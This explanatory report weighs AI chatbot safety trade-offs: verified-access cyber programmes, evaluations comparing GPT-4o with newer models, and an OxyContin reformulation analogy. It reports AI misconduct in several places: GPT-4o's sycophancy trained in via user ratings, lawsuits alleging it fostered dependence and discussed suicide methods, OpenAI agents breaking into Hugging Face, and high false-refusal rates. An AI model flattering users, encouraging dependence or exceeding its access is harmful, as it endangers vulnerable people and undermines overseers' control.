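In October 2025 Altman announced an adult mode for ChatGPT, promising erotica for verified adults, and OpenAI then delayed it twice. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Critics feared that the mode would encourage unhealthy attachment and expose minors to sexual content. TechSpot reported that OpenAI confirmed the hold and said it was concentrating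 on other products. OpenAI also wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September the Brazilian outlet A Crítica reported, in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), that the mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

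There are therefore no uptake figures. Adults who want this material have to use other services, such as xAI's Grok, which already has a racier mode and looser limits.

OpenAI did build part of the age check. In January it said that age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18, would support the planned adult version. So far it has used the technology to add restrictions. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began moving every user it detects as under 18 to a version with no romantic language or implied feelings. Two months later, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found that the promised protections were not working properly (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). The finding concerns what teenagers get after OpenAI identifies them, so it does not show that age prediction fails. But it will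 make it harder to convince critics that OpenAI could keep minors out of an erotic mode.

### Verified access for professionals

Security professionals have had more success getting models that refuse less. OpenAI offers them two tiers of access through its Daybreak programme. Anthropic has had three tiers since October, and its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes them in detail.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
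|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | General models without the filters that block security requests |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations doing advanced testing | Models trained to refuse fewer security requests |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities |
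| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and development of attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |

OpenAI's two tiers differ more than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced security requests. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with Blue access, which removes the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model in the Red tier, completed 95.0%. The trained safeguard blocked almost all of these requests, and OpenAI had to train a different model to remove it. The test is weak evidence about the routine defensive work that Blue is for, because OpenAI chose requests at the risky end.

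Applicants have to prove who they are. An individual who wants Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants Red Team Access must show evidence such as testers' certificates or a recognised accreditation, and must confirm that it runs background checks. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. OpenAI also checks identity, and since September it has required individual members to use hardware security keys.

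Anthropic bans extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. In May, before the two Daybreak tiers existed, OpenAI said in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that its safeguards would still block stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. At the highest tiers, though, the same technique can be a crime or a paid test, depending on whether the system's owner agreed to it. A model often can't determine whether the owner agreed, so the main protection is knowing who the user is.

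Demand for these programmes seems strong, although the evidence is indirect. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but warns that high demand is causing delays. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion for subsidised access, training and other support. This evidence does not show how many people have joined, or how many of them would otherwise have used an uncensored model.

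Biologists have few documented options beyond OpenAI's special access programme, even though false refusals are a serious problem in both fields.

### The trade-off in approving users

The best argument for approved access is that the developer can still oversee the people who use it. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time. It can't do either with someone running an uncensored model at home. Once honest professionals have approved access, a developer can also be stricter with everyone else without blocking as much legitimate work.

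However, an identity check doesn't show what someone intends to do. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and rejected applicants can try again after seven. A patient impostor with real documents could probably get Defense Access, which is a good reason to demand more evidence for higher levels of access. Anthropic lists the risk that capabilities "could be diverted" among its reasons for rejecting organisations, and is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

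Honest users can also cause harm. OpenAI concedes that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk not only from misuse but also from misalignment, where the model may do something nobody asked for. When OpenAI launched the Daybreak tiers, it was still investigating how its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, though it said GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

An adult mode from a respectable company could make a risky habit seem normal. People who would never visit an obscure erotic chatbot might try the one already on their phone, and some might become dependent on it. OpenAI would attract new users and also win people back from less careful services, and nobody knows which group would be larger. Given how attached people became to GPT-4o without any erotic mode, OpenAI had good reason to wait.

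Verification is easier to justify for security work, where the benefits reach other people and applicants can prove what they do. It doesn't help most of the people in the British survey, who were curious, bored or looking for an answer. A novelist has no certificate to submit, and someone who runs a model at home for privacy is unlikely to send a company their passport and a selfie. Fewer false refusals in the ordinary product would probably help these users more than another access programme.

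## Whether the earlier version was in fact less safe

Many of its defenders said the newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested that claim by putting three OpenAI models through the same emotionally difficult conversations. They expected GPT-4o to score higher on empathy, but it didn't. It was worse than the newer models at noticing that someone was in danger, but better at avoiding risky advice.

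### Fourteen scripted conversations

A clinical psychologist designed 14 scripts of ten user messages each. Eight dealt with mental health, including grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. The other six were conversations with an AI companion, with characters including a lonely retiree, a teenager who wants an AI friend and a user who tries to guilt-trip the model into giving unsafe medical advice. In a typical script, the user opens up, presses for advice, grows attached to the model and raises a new problem before the conversation settles down.

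Keeman and Keeman ran every script five times on each model, which produced 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six scales, with the conversation so far as context. The newest model was GPT-5-mini, a small model in the GPT-5 family. The reasoning model o4-mini was included because a configuration error had put it in GPT-4o's place.

| Scale | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
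|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Reliability (accuracy, suitable referrals) | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |
| Boundary safety (a suitable relationship with the user) | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |
| Weighted composite | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | 0.582 |

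The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the models were the same, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The differences in empathy scores don't meet that threshold, and the models' averages are only 0.1 apart, with GPT-4o the lowest. But the test may have hidden a real difference. All three models scored close to 9, which left little room at the top of the scale. Each also had a system prompt with the instruction "Be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations", which could make a model that is cold by default seem warm.

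The newer models detected crises better but gave riskier advice. Advice safety dropped most in the panic-attack script, from an average of 9.68 for GPT-4o to 7.64 for GPT-5-mini. When asked whether to stop taking a medicine, GPT-4o reliably referred people to their doctor, while the newer models were more likely to discuss the question.

The composite hides this trade-off and depends on how its parts are weighted. Crisis detection counts for 30% and advice safety for 20%. Swapping these weights would eliminate GPT-5-mini's lead of 0.13. Giving crisis detection more weight is reasonable because a missed crisis can be fatal, but someone who mainly asks a chatbot about medication might want advice safety to count for more.

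### A teenager in distress, turn by turn

In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress, and there are signs of danger from the first message. GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third messages, where the teenager discloses more. The five runs differed widely. GPT-4o failed to recognise the crisis in two of them, and some replies scored 0 or 1, although the scale is supposed to start at 1. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8.

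GPT-4o did better later in the conversation. Its overall average was 6.76, so its other eight replies must have averaged about 7.5. By the last three turns, when the scripts resolve, all the models usually scored 9 or 10. A tester who looked only at the average would see a mediocre result and miss the early failure. The scripted teenager keeps writing no matter how the model replies, but a real one who felt ignored after the second message might have stopped.

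GPT-4o was also slow in the script about suicidal thoughts. It scored 6.0 on the first reply, against 8.6 for GPT-5-mini, and caught up only around the ninth, when the user had made the danger explicit. In the script about the lonely retiree, every model began at 10 because there was no crisis to detect at first. By the eighth turn, the retiree had shown signs of growing dependent on the AI. GPT-4o missed them and had dropped to 4.0, while GPT-5-mini was still at 9.87. The retiree is probably closer to GPT-4o's most attached users than the teenager is.

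Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's unevenness also explains why people loved it, because a model whose replies vary more will occasionally be brilliant, and people remember the best moments. However, GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's (standard deviations of 0.73 and 0.63), and o4-mini's varied most of all, yet users did not become devoted to it. The researchers reply that few ordinary users ever talked to o4-mini, which may be true. A simpler explanation is that people missed GPT-4o's familiarity, its style or its tendency to agree with them, which the empathy scale was not designed to measure.

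### Which GPT-4o, and which successor?

In February 2026, OpenAI removed only one alias for GPT-4o. The August 2024 snapshot that Keeman and Keeman tested stayed available, although they write that API access to GPT-4o ended that month. That snapshot is older than the GPT-4o most campaigners remember, so the coalition that wants the March 2025 version published is asking for a model that Keeman and Keeman did not test.

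According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, GPT-4o's direct successor in ChatGPT was a fast model called gpt-5-main, not GPT-5-mini. The mini model in the API belongs to the reasoning branch of the family and succeeded o4-mini. Someone who opened ChatGPT in August 2025 and found GPT-4o gone would usually have been talking to gpt-5-main. The API test also left out ChatGPT's system prompt, its memory of earlier chats and its routing of sensitive messages.

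The scoring also has weaknesses. The judge, EmpathyC, is a commercial product sold by a company that one of the paper's two authors founded, and no human experts checked its scores. AI judges are known to be swayed by style, and the paper cites research in which superficial features such as apologies shifted their safety preferences by up to 98%. Wording alone is unlikely to explain the large gap in the self-harm script, since all five GPT-5-mini runs outscored all five GPT-4o runs. The advice result is less secure because it depends on where the judge draws the line between helpful information and unsafe advice, and clinicians might disagree about that too.

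### OpenAI's comparisons

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compared GPT-4o with the version of GPT-5 that became ChatGPT's default on 3 October 2025. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and judged whether each was desirable. OpenAI also used an automated grader to compare the October version with the GPT-5 of 15 August.

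| Kind of conversation | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, by clinicians' ratings | August GPT-5, replies meeting OpenAI's standard | October GPT-5, replies meeting OpenAI's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are the best evidence that GPT-4o was less safe for vulnerable users. The clinicians treat patients, and their ratings are consistent with Keeman and Keeman's results on crisis detection. But OpenAI chose the conversations and reported only the percentage reductions. A 42% reduction could mean that undesired replies fell from 50% of the total to 29%, or from 5% to 3%. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies, which is only a moderate rate, since two people choosing between "desirable"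 and "undesirable" at random would agree about half the time.

A week after OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the version of GPT-5 it was running met the company's standard on emotional reliance only half the time in automated tests. OpenAI could not have known this then, because its tests for emotional reliance and mental health did not yet exist. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes running them on the August model afterwards, but the company published no score for GPT-4o alongside the results. The people who demanded GPT-4o back that August may therefore have been asking for a model no worse than its replacement in this respect, though by October they were probably asking for a worse one.

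OpenAI built these tests around cases in which its existing models had done badly, so a newer model would usually score better on them even if it were no safer overall. OpenAI's estimates from real conversations are a useful check because it did not choose those conversations for the old model's failures, though the estimates also depend on its own definitions. They suggest that replies falling short of its standard became about 65% rarer in conversations about mental health and self-harm between August and October, and about 80% rarer in those about emotional reliance.

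OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The two groups overlap somewhat. If ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, each group would contain about 1.2 million people.

### How GPT-4o became over-agreeable

Critics of GPT-4o object most to its sycophancy, which became excessive in April 2025. The following month, OpenAI blamed several changes that had each looked helpful on their own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often reward replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the new signal had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats may also have made the problem worse in some cases. Some expert testers had said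 before the launch that the updated model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its test results and a small trial with users looked good.

Restoring the earlier weights removed the extreme behaviour, but the model still flattered people more than its successor did. In OpenAI's tests for the launch of GPT-5, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and gpt-5-main scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, gpt-5-main gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI achieved this by scoring replies for sycophancy during training and rewarding low scores. After that training, a good result on OpenAI's own tests is to be expected, so the trials with real users are more convincing evidence.

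Sycophancy also helps to explain why Keeman and Keeman's empathy scores may have little to do with what users miss. Their test used ten-message scripts written in advance, so the scripted users could not respond to flattery. When a model approves of a real person's doubts or grand plans, the person may come back with bolder ones, and over weeks the model's agreement and the person's confidence can reinforce each other.

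### What the lawsuits allege

The most serious claims about GPT-4o come from court documents. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged their son's dependence on it, discouraged him from confiding in his family and discussed methods of suicide with him. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its reply that November, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safety measures.

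Seven more lawsuits followed in California the same month. Four concerned people who had died by suicide, and the other three were brought by people who said ChatGPT had fed delusions or caused other psychological harm. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative.

These are one side's allegations. If true, they show how badly a long relationship with GPT-4o could go, which no scripted test can do. They cannot establish how often this happened, or whether the same person would have been safer with another model. GPT-4o was the default for more than a year, so many tragedies would involve it even if it were no worse than its rivals.

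### When the newer model scores lower

OpenAI's safety reports also contain results that favour the older model. gpt-5-main, which replaced GPT-4o, did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content, although OpenAI's researchers judged the sexual replies to be low in severity. The newer model did better on requests for help with violent and non-violent crimes.

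Making a model warmer may also make it less safe. GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, was more conversational than its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the model scored slightly lower than the October GPT-5 on emotional reliance and mental health, but higher than the August version. In early trials with real users, its results again looked slightly worse on emotional reliance but slightly better on mental health, though both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

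Self-harm scores fell in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), 96.7% of replies from the last version of GPT-5.5 Instant complied with policy in simulated conversations where the "user" adapts to the model's replies, compared with 90.1% from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the violation rate tripled. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies in its trials with real users and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

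The clearest case of an earlier version being safer is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report for an October update. It includes tests of whether replies to users under 18 follow stricter rules for teenagers. On sexual content, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.904, down from 0.984 for GPT-5.6 Luna, so about one reply in ten broke the rules, up from one in sixty. The emotional reliance score fell further, from 0.927 to 0.734, as the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported in *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026) (roughly, "GPT-6 is free from today, refuses less and talks more"). More than a quarter of Luna's replies in that test failed. OpenAI began giving GPT-6 Luna to free users on 8 October, and many of the teenagers on ChatGPT probably use the free version.

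The tests use deliberately hard cases, so a typical teenager would not encounter failures at these rates. OpenAI ran its August tests on the models without system safeguards. If it did the same in October, ChatGPT's extra protections for teenagers should catch some of the failures. However, Common Sense Media found that those protections were not working properly.

The same update also brought improvements. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol resisted jailbreaks spread over several messages better than GPT-5.6 Sol had, and made fewer factual errors than their predecessors on almost every measure. Not every GPT-6 model got worse for teenagers. OpenAI reports that the more capable GPT-6 Astra applies its age limits more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. Among voice models, OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 scored higher than the older voice mode in all eight categories of a test with artificial prompts, including self-harm,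 where the score rose from 0.72 to 0.98.

An older model can therefore be safer or less safe than a newer one, depending on who is using it. On these results, a 17-year-old in crisis was better off with GPT-5-mini than with GPT-4o, while someone asking for advice about panic attacks may have been better off with GPT-4o. A teenager on the free version who was becoming attached to ChatGPT had reason to prefer GPT-5.6 to GPT-6. A developer that calls its new model "safer" should say which users it is safer for and which harm it reduces.

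## What opioid reformulation and diversion showed

Making a product safer doesn't always make people safer, and researchers disagree about whether it did in the case of the painkiller OxyContin. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the tablet with one much harder to crush. Misuse of OxyContin fell, but deaths from heroin, an illegal and more dangerous opioid, began to rise the next month.

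### The old tablet and the new one

Purdue launched OxyContin in 1996. It contains oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine, and each tablet releases its dose slowly enough to relieve pain for 12 hours. A tablet therefore has to hold a lot of the drug. OxyContin came in strengths of up to 80 milligrams, while Percocet, an ordinary oxycodone pill, contains at most 10. Anyone who crushed an OxyContin tablet got the full dose at once, with a high risk of addiction and overdose.

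Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, at first expected the slow release to make OxyContin less attractive to misuse, according to Alpert, Powell and Pacula's *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018). But by 2010 the drug was one of the most misused painkillers in the country and was earning more than $3 billion a year. Purdue had pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading people about the risk of addiction.

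The new tablet turned gummy when crushed but relieved pain just as well when swallowed. The FDA approved it in April 2010. Purdue stopped shipping the old tablets on 5 August and began shipping the new ones four days later. It gave no public notice, according to Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*. Pharmacies sold off their remaining stock, so the change took a few months to reach everyone. The old form made up 7.4% of OxyContin prescriptions by January 2011 and 0.6% by that December.

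The old tablet never returned to the market. When its patent protection ended in April 2013, the FDA announced that it would not approve generic copies because the tablet's benefits no longer outweighed its risks, according to a 2017 draft of the paper by Alpert and colleagues.

The new tablet did not stop people from swallowing too many, and some users found ways to defeat its protection, though the effort probably deterred most of them. Anyone who had been crushing OxyContin could now swallow it, find another pill, turn to heroin or stop. In a survey of 153 OxyContin users in addiction treatment, which Alpert and colleagues cite, a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of that third, or about 23% of the sample, had switched to heroin. Only 3% of the sample had given up drugs altogether. People in treatment are more seriously addicted than most users, so the national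 share who switched to heroin was probably lower.

### More heroin deaths where misuse had been common

The new tablet reached the whole country at once, which makes its effect hard to separate from other changes around 2010. Alpert and colleagues therefore compared states. They used a large national survey to estimate the rate of OxyContin misuse in each state between 2004 and 2009, counting people who took it without a prescription or only for the feeling it gave. The yearly rate ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new tablet pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen more in states with higher rates of misuse.

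After OxyContin was reformulated in 2010, heroin deaths rose more in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common. Before then, those states had no more heroin deaths than other states, and their heroin deaths were not growing any faster. For each extra percentage point of earlier misuse, OxyContin misuse fell by a further 0.8 points after the change, and by 2013 there were 2.5 more heroin deaths a year per 100,000 people. No two states were a full percentage point apart, so it is more realistic to consider a state one standard deviation above the average in earlier misuse. Such a state had about 0.57 extra heroin deaths per 100,000, roughly half the typical rate before the change.

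Alpert and colleagues tested several other explanations for the rise in heroin deaths. Their results changed little when they accounted for the prescription databases that states were setting up at the time, or when they left out Florida, which was closing clinics that sold opioids freely. Heroin prices had not fallen further in the states with more OxyContin misuse. The most convincing test used misuse of painkillers in general. Most other opioid policies would have affected all painkillers, but general misuse did not predict a rise in heroin deaths once the researchers had accounted for OxyContin misuse.

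The paper's best-known estimate is that the new tablet may explain up to 80% of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The researchers calculated that the heroin death rate rose by 101% over those years, then used their results to predict a 21% rise in a state where nobody had misused OxyContin. The difference of 80 percentage points is about four-fifths of the actual growth. Every state had some misuse, even Illinois, so the calculation extends the pattern beyond the data, and 80% is best read as an upper estimate.

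The size of the fall in misuse also depends on the starting point. Nationally, misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Across states, the extra fall is 0.8 points against a baseline of 2008 and 2009, when misuse in the worst-affected states was unusually high, but 0.4 points against a baseline of 2004 to 2007. Some of the apparent success may therefore have been misuse returning to normal after two bad years.

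The new tablet did not detectably change total overdose deaths in its first three years, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Deaths from oxycodone and similar drugs seem to have fallen in the states where misuse had been most common, while deaths from heroin and fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, rose.

### The timing, and the supply of heroin

Evans and colleagues used monthly and quarterly data because annual figures cannot show whether heroin deaths turned upwards in August 2010 or some months earlier. For each series, they tested every possible turning point from the start of 2009 to the end of 2011 and chose the one where the trend changed most sharply. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb steeply in September. Drug Enforcement Administration data on shipments of seven other opioids show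 no significant downturn in any of them at that point, so a general decline in opioid prescribing is an unlikely explanation.

This timing is the best evidence that the new tablet started the surge. It tells us less about how much of the later growth the tablet caused, because a market that has begun to expand can keep expanding for other reasons. According to *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids*, some research also indicates that the move from pills to heroin began before 2010. Heroin deaths had been rising since 2007, but far more slowly.

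Evans and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the trend of heroin and opioid deaths combined after the new tablet came out. They are often cited for the finding that each opioid death the tablet prevented led to one extra death from heroin. Their result is consistent with that, but also with a small net saving of lives.

The results differed by place. Evans and colleagues sorted states into four groups by whether they had received a lot of oxycodone and whether they had many heroin deaths in 2008 and 2009. They used heroin deaths as a sign of how easy heroin was to buy.

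| Oxycodone shipments before the change | Heroin deaths before the change | Growth in combined heroin and opioid deaths afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Slower |
| Low | High | Slower |
| High | Low | Slower |
| High | High | Slightly faster |

The last two groups both had plenty of oxycodone to misuse, but combined deaths slowed only where heroin was scarce, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014). The new tablet may have saved lives in places where people who gave up OxyContin had trouble finding heroin. However, a state's heroin deaths are only a rough guide to supply, and states with an established heroin trade probably differed from the others in ways that also affected overdoses.

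Heroin is so much more dangerous than painkillers that even a minority of users switching to it can cancel the benefit of reformulation. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15% of people who misuse painkillers die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users. On those figures, if three in ten of the people who gave up pills took up heroin, the number of deaths would stay the same. The real threshold could be lower, since people new to heroin cannot judge the strength of what they have bought.

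### Opana ER, the legal alternative

Besides heroin, some users also switched to Opana ER, another slow-release painkiller, which was still easy to crush. Its active ingredient, oxymorphone, is about twice as strong as oxycodone by weight. Its maker, Endo, had launched it in 2006, but it had only a small share of the market until Purdue reformulated OxyContin.

Graham, de New and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, tracked OxyContin and Opana ER using records of opioid shipments to pharmacies, hospitals and doctors. Use of Opana ER roughly doubled in the 18 months after OxyContin was reformulated. By January 2012, its growth equaled about 41% of the fall in OxyContin use nationally. Opana ER replaced almost all of the lost OxyContin in Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan, but only about 3% in New Hampshire, Maine and Hawaii.

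The 41% figure compares two national totals, so it does not prove that the same people switched. Graham and colleagues checked whether Opana ER use grew most in the states that had used the most OxyContin, and got estimates of 50% by one method and 28% by another. They consider the higher estimate inflated because Opana ER use was already growing faster in those states. Some of the new users must have been ordinary pain patients whose doctors had changed their prescriptions. But the main practical difference between the two drugs at the time was that people could still crush Opana ER, so misuse probably explains much of the growth.

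In February 2012 Endo brought out a crush-resistant version of Opana ER, and use of the drug soon fell back to its level before the OxyContin change of August 2010. In states where Opana ER had been popular, deaths from prescription opioids had continued to rise after that change, while heroin deaths grew no faster than elsewhere. After Endo changed its tablet, heroin deaths in those states rose sharply. Opana ER seems to have delayed the move to heroin for some people, and may have created new addictions in the meantime.

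The new Opana ER also caused harm of its own. The FDA had refused to let Endo advertise some of the tablet's supposed protections because people could still prepare it for injection. Many who had been snorting the drug apparently started injecting it, which contributed to an HIV outbreak in Indiana in 2015. The FDA pushed for the drug's removal in 2017, and Endo complied. A tablet that blocks one form of misuse can evidently increase harm if people can still misuse it in a more dangerous way.

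Graham and colleagues also estimated that if Opana ER use had not grown after August 2010, heroin deaths would have risen by 231% between 2009 and 2016 instead of 343%, and all opioid deaths by 62% instead of 112%. However, Endo's sales staff targeted doctors who already prescribed a lot of OxyContin, so Opana ER went to places with serious opioid problems. The researchers accounted for earlier OxyContin use, but if deaths were going to rise faster in those places anyway, they would have attributed too many deaths to Opana ER.

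### What happened once fentanyl arrived

In response to the early findings, supporters of the new tablet reasonably argued that although people already addicted to OxyContin might switch to heroin, fewer new people would become addicted, so deaths would fall in the long run. Evans and colleagues thought this possible but expected the benefit to be small, at roughly 120 fewer deaths a year.

Early studies had found no clear change in total overdose deaths. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison of states to 2017 and found that the states most exposed to the new tablet were clearly doing worse by then. In states with more OxyContin misuse before 2010, heroin deaths rose faster until 2016, and deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly illegally made fentanyl, rose faster from 2013. By 2017, a state one standard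 deviation above the average in earlier misuse had 4.5 extra deaths from synthetic opioids per 100,000 people a year, and 4.7 extra overdose deaths of all kinds.

Powell and Pacula attribute this to growth in the illegal market. Former OxyContin users increased demand, and dealers responded by using fentanyl as a cheap filler in what they sold as heroin. Fentanyl then spread to other drugs. Cocaine deaths that also involved a synthetic opioid rose faster in the more exposed states, while other cocaine deaths did not. This suggests that the new tablet may have harmed people who had never used OxyContin.

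They found no sign that fewer people were becoming addicted. First-time treatment admissions for heroin rose in the more exposed states. Admissions are an imperfect measure because they also depend on clinic capacity and how well each state keeps records, but a large fall in new addiction should have been visible by then.

The later results need more caution than the early ones. Two groups of states with the same heroin trend in 2009 would plausibly have stayed on similar paths until 2011, but it is harder to be sure that they would have done so until 2017. If fentanyl reached the states with a history of OxyContin misuse first for some unrelated reason, the method would wrongly attribute the resulting deaths to the new tablet. Powell and Pacula adjusted for general painkiller misuse and several features of each state's population, and the results persisted. These checks make an unrelated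 cause less likely, but they cannot account for every difference in how dealers worked.

### Poison-centre calls and surveys of users

Other evidence is more favourable. In *Changes in oxycodone and heroin exposures in the National Poison Data System*, Coplan, Kale and colleagues (2013) compared the number of calls to US poison centres in the year before the reformulation with the number in the two years after it.

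| Drug | Calls about abuse per quarter, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OxyContin | 130 | 83 | −36% |
| Other products containing only oxycodone | 229 | 273 | +20% |
| Heroin | 356 | 505 | +42% |

All five of the researchers worked for Purdue, and the FDA had required the company to do the study. Their results support the claim that the new tablet reduced abuse of OxyContin. Calls about the 80-milligram tablet, the most attractive one to crush, fell by 59%. But only a minority of the calls were about OxyContin. There were 47 fewer calls a quarter about OxyContin, 45 more about other oxycodone and 149 more about heroin, so the total for the three rose by about a fifth. Heroin calls were already rising by 3.4% a quarter before the new tablet and rose by 5.8% a quarter afterwards, so the tablet did not cause all of the heroin increase.

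The calls also show a benefit that studies of overdose deaths can easily miss. Accidental exposures to OxyContin fell by 39%, and by 51% among children aged one to two and a half, who often put tablets in their mouths. Dosing errors affecting patients fell by 20%. These people had no reason to look for a substitute, so the new tablet was safer for them.

In *The impact of the abuse-deterrent reformulation of extended-release OxyContin*, Wolff, Dowd and colleagues (2020) questioned whether OxyContin users had switched to heroin at all. Four of the nine researchers worked at the FDA. The team used the same national survey as Alpert and colleagues but looked at individuals. Among adults who had misused a painkiller before the change, they compared 17,000 who had misused OxyContin with 64,400 who had misused only other painkillers. If the new tablet had driven people to heroin, heroin use should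 have grown more in the OxyContin group.

The table gives the share of each group who reported each behaviour in the past year, before (2005–2010) and after (2011–2014) the change. An odds ratio below 1 means that the behaviour was less common in the OxyContin group than the trend in the other group would predict.

| Behaviour in the past year | OxyContin group | Other painkillers only | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
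|---|---|---|---|
| Misused a painkiller | 55.8% → 41.9% | 29.7% → 23.8% | 0.79 (0.69 to 0.90) |
| Used heroin | 5.6% → 7.4% | 0.5% → 0.7% | 1.01 (0.70 to 1.48) |
| Used heroin for the first time | 1.7% → 1.7% | 0.1% → 0.2% | 0.42 (0.22 to 0.82) |

Painkiller misuse fell further in the OxyContin group, which suggests that some people stopped misusing pills altogether. More surprisingly, the odds of starting heroin were 58% lower than expected, and Wolff and colleagues concluded that any increase in heroin deaths probably did not come from people switching from OxyContin.

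That conclusion depends heavily on the comparison group. The rate at which people started using heroin stayed at 1.7% in the OxyContin group, while it roughly doubled from almost nothing in the other group. An odds ratio compares proportional changes, so a tiny increase from a tiny base can affect it greatly. In percentage points, however, heroin use rose more in the OxyContin group, by 1.8 points compared with 0.2 in the other. Both comparisons are legitimate, and we can't tell from the data which one better predicts what would have happened without the new tablet.

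Wolff and colleagues also cite work by Jones and colleagues that found no significant difference in OxyContin misuse between 2006–2009 and 2013, though most other studies found a clear fall. If Jones and colleagues were right, the new tablet had less effect than both its supporters and its critics assume.

### Why studies of states and individuals disagree

The survey leaves out many of the people most likely to die of an overdose. It does not cover people in prisons or other institutions, or homeless people outside shelters and similar housing, and it cannot interview anyone who has already died. Death records cover everyone, so if the heaviest OxyContin users moved to heroin and then lost their homes or died, state death rates would rise while the survey results changed little.

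Wolff and colleagues' measure of heroin use also shows only whether someone took the drug in the past year, not how much. A person who tried it once in 2009 and injected it every day in 2012 would count as a user in both years, despite a much higher risk of death in 2012. Many OxyContin users had already taken heroin before the change. If some then used much more of it once their pills stopped working, deaths could rise sharply without many people trying heroin for the first time. Wolff and colleagues measured heroin addiction separately. It rose from 3.6% to 5.7% of the OxyContin group, but the comparison with the other group was too imprecise to rule out either a large rise or a large fall (odds ratio 1.06, 0.66 to 1.72).

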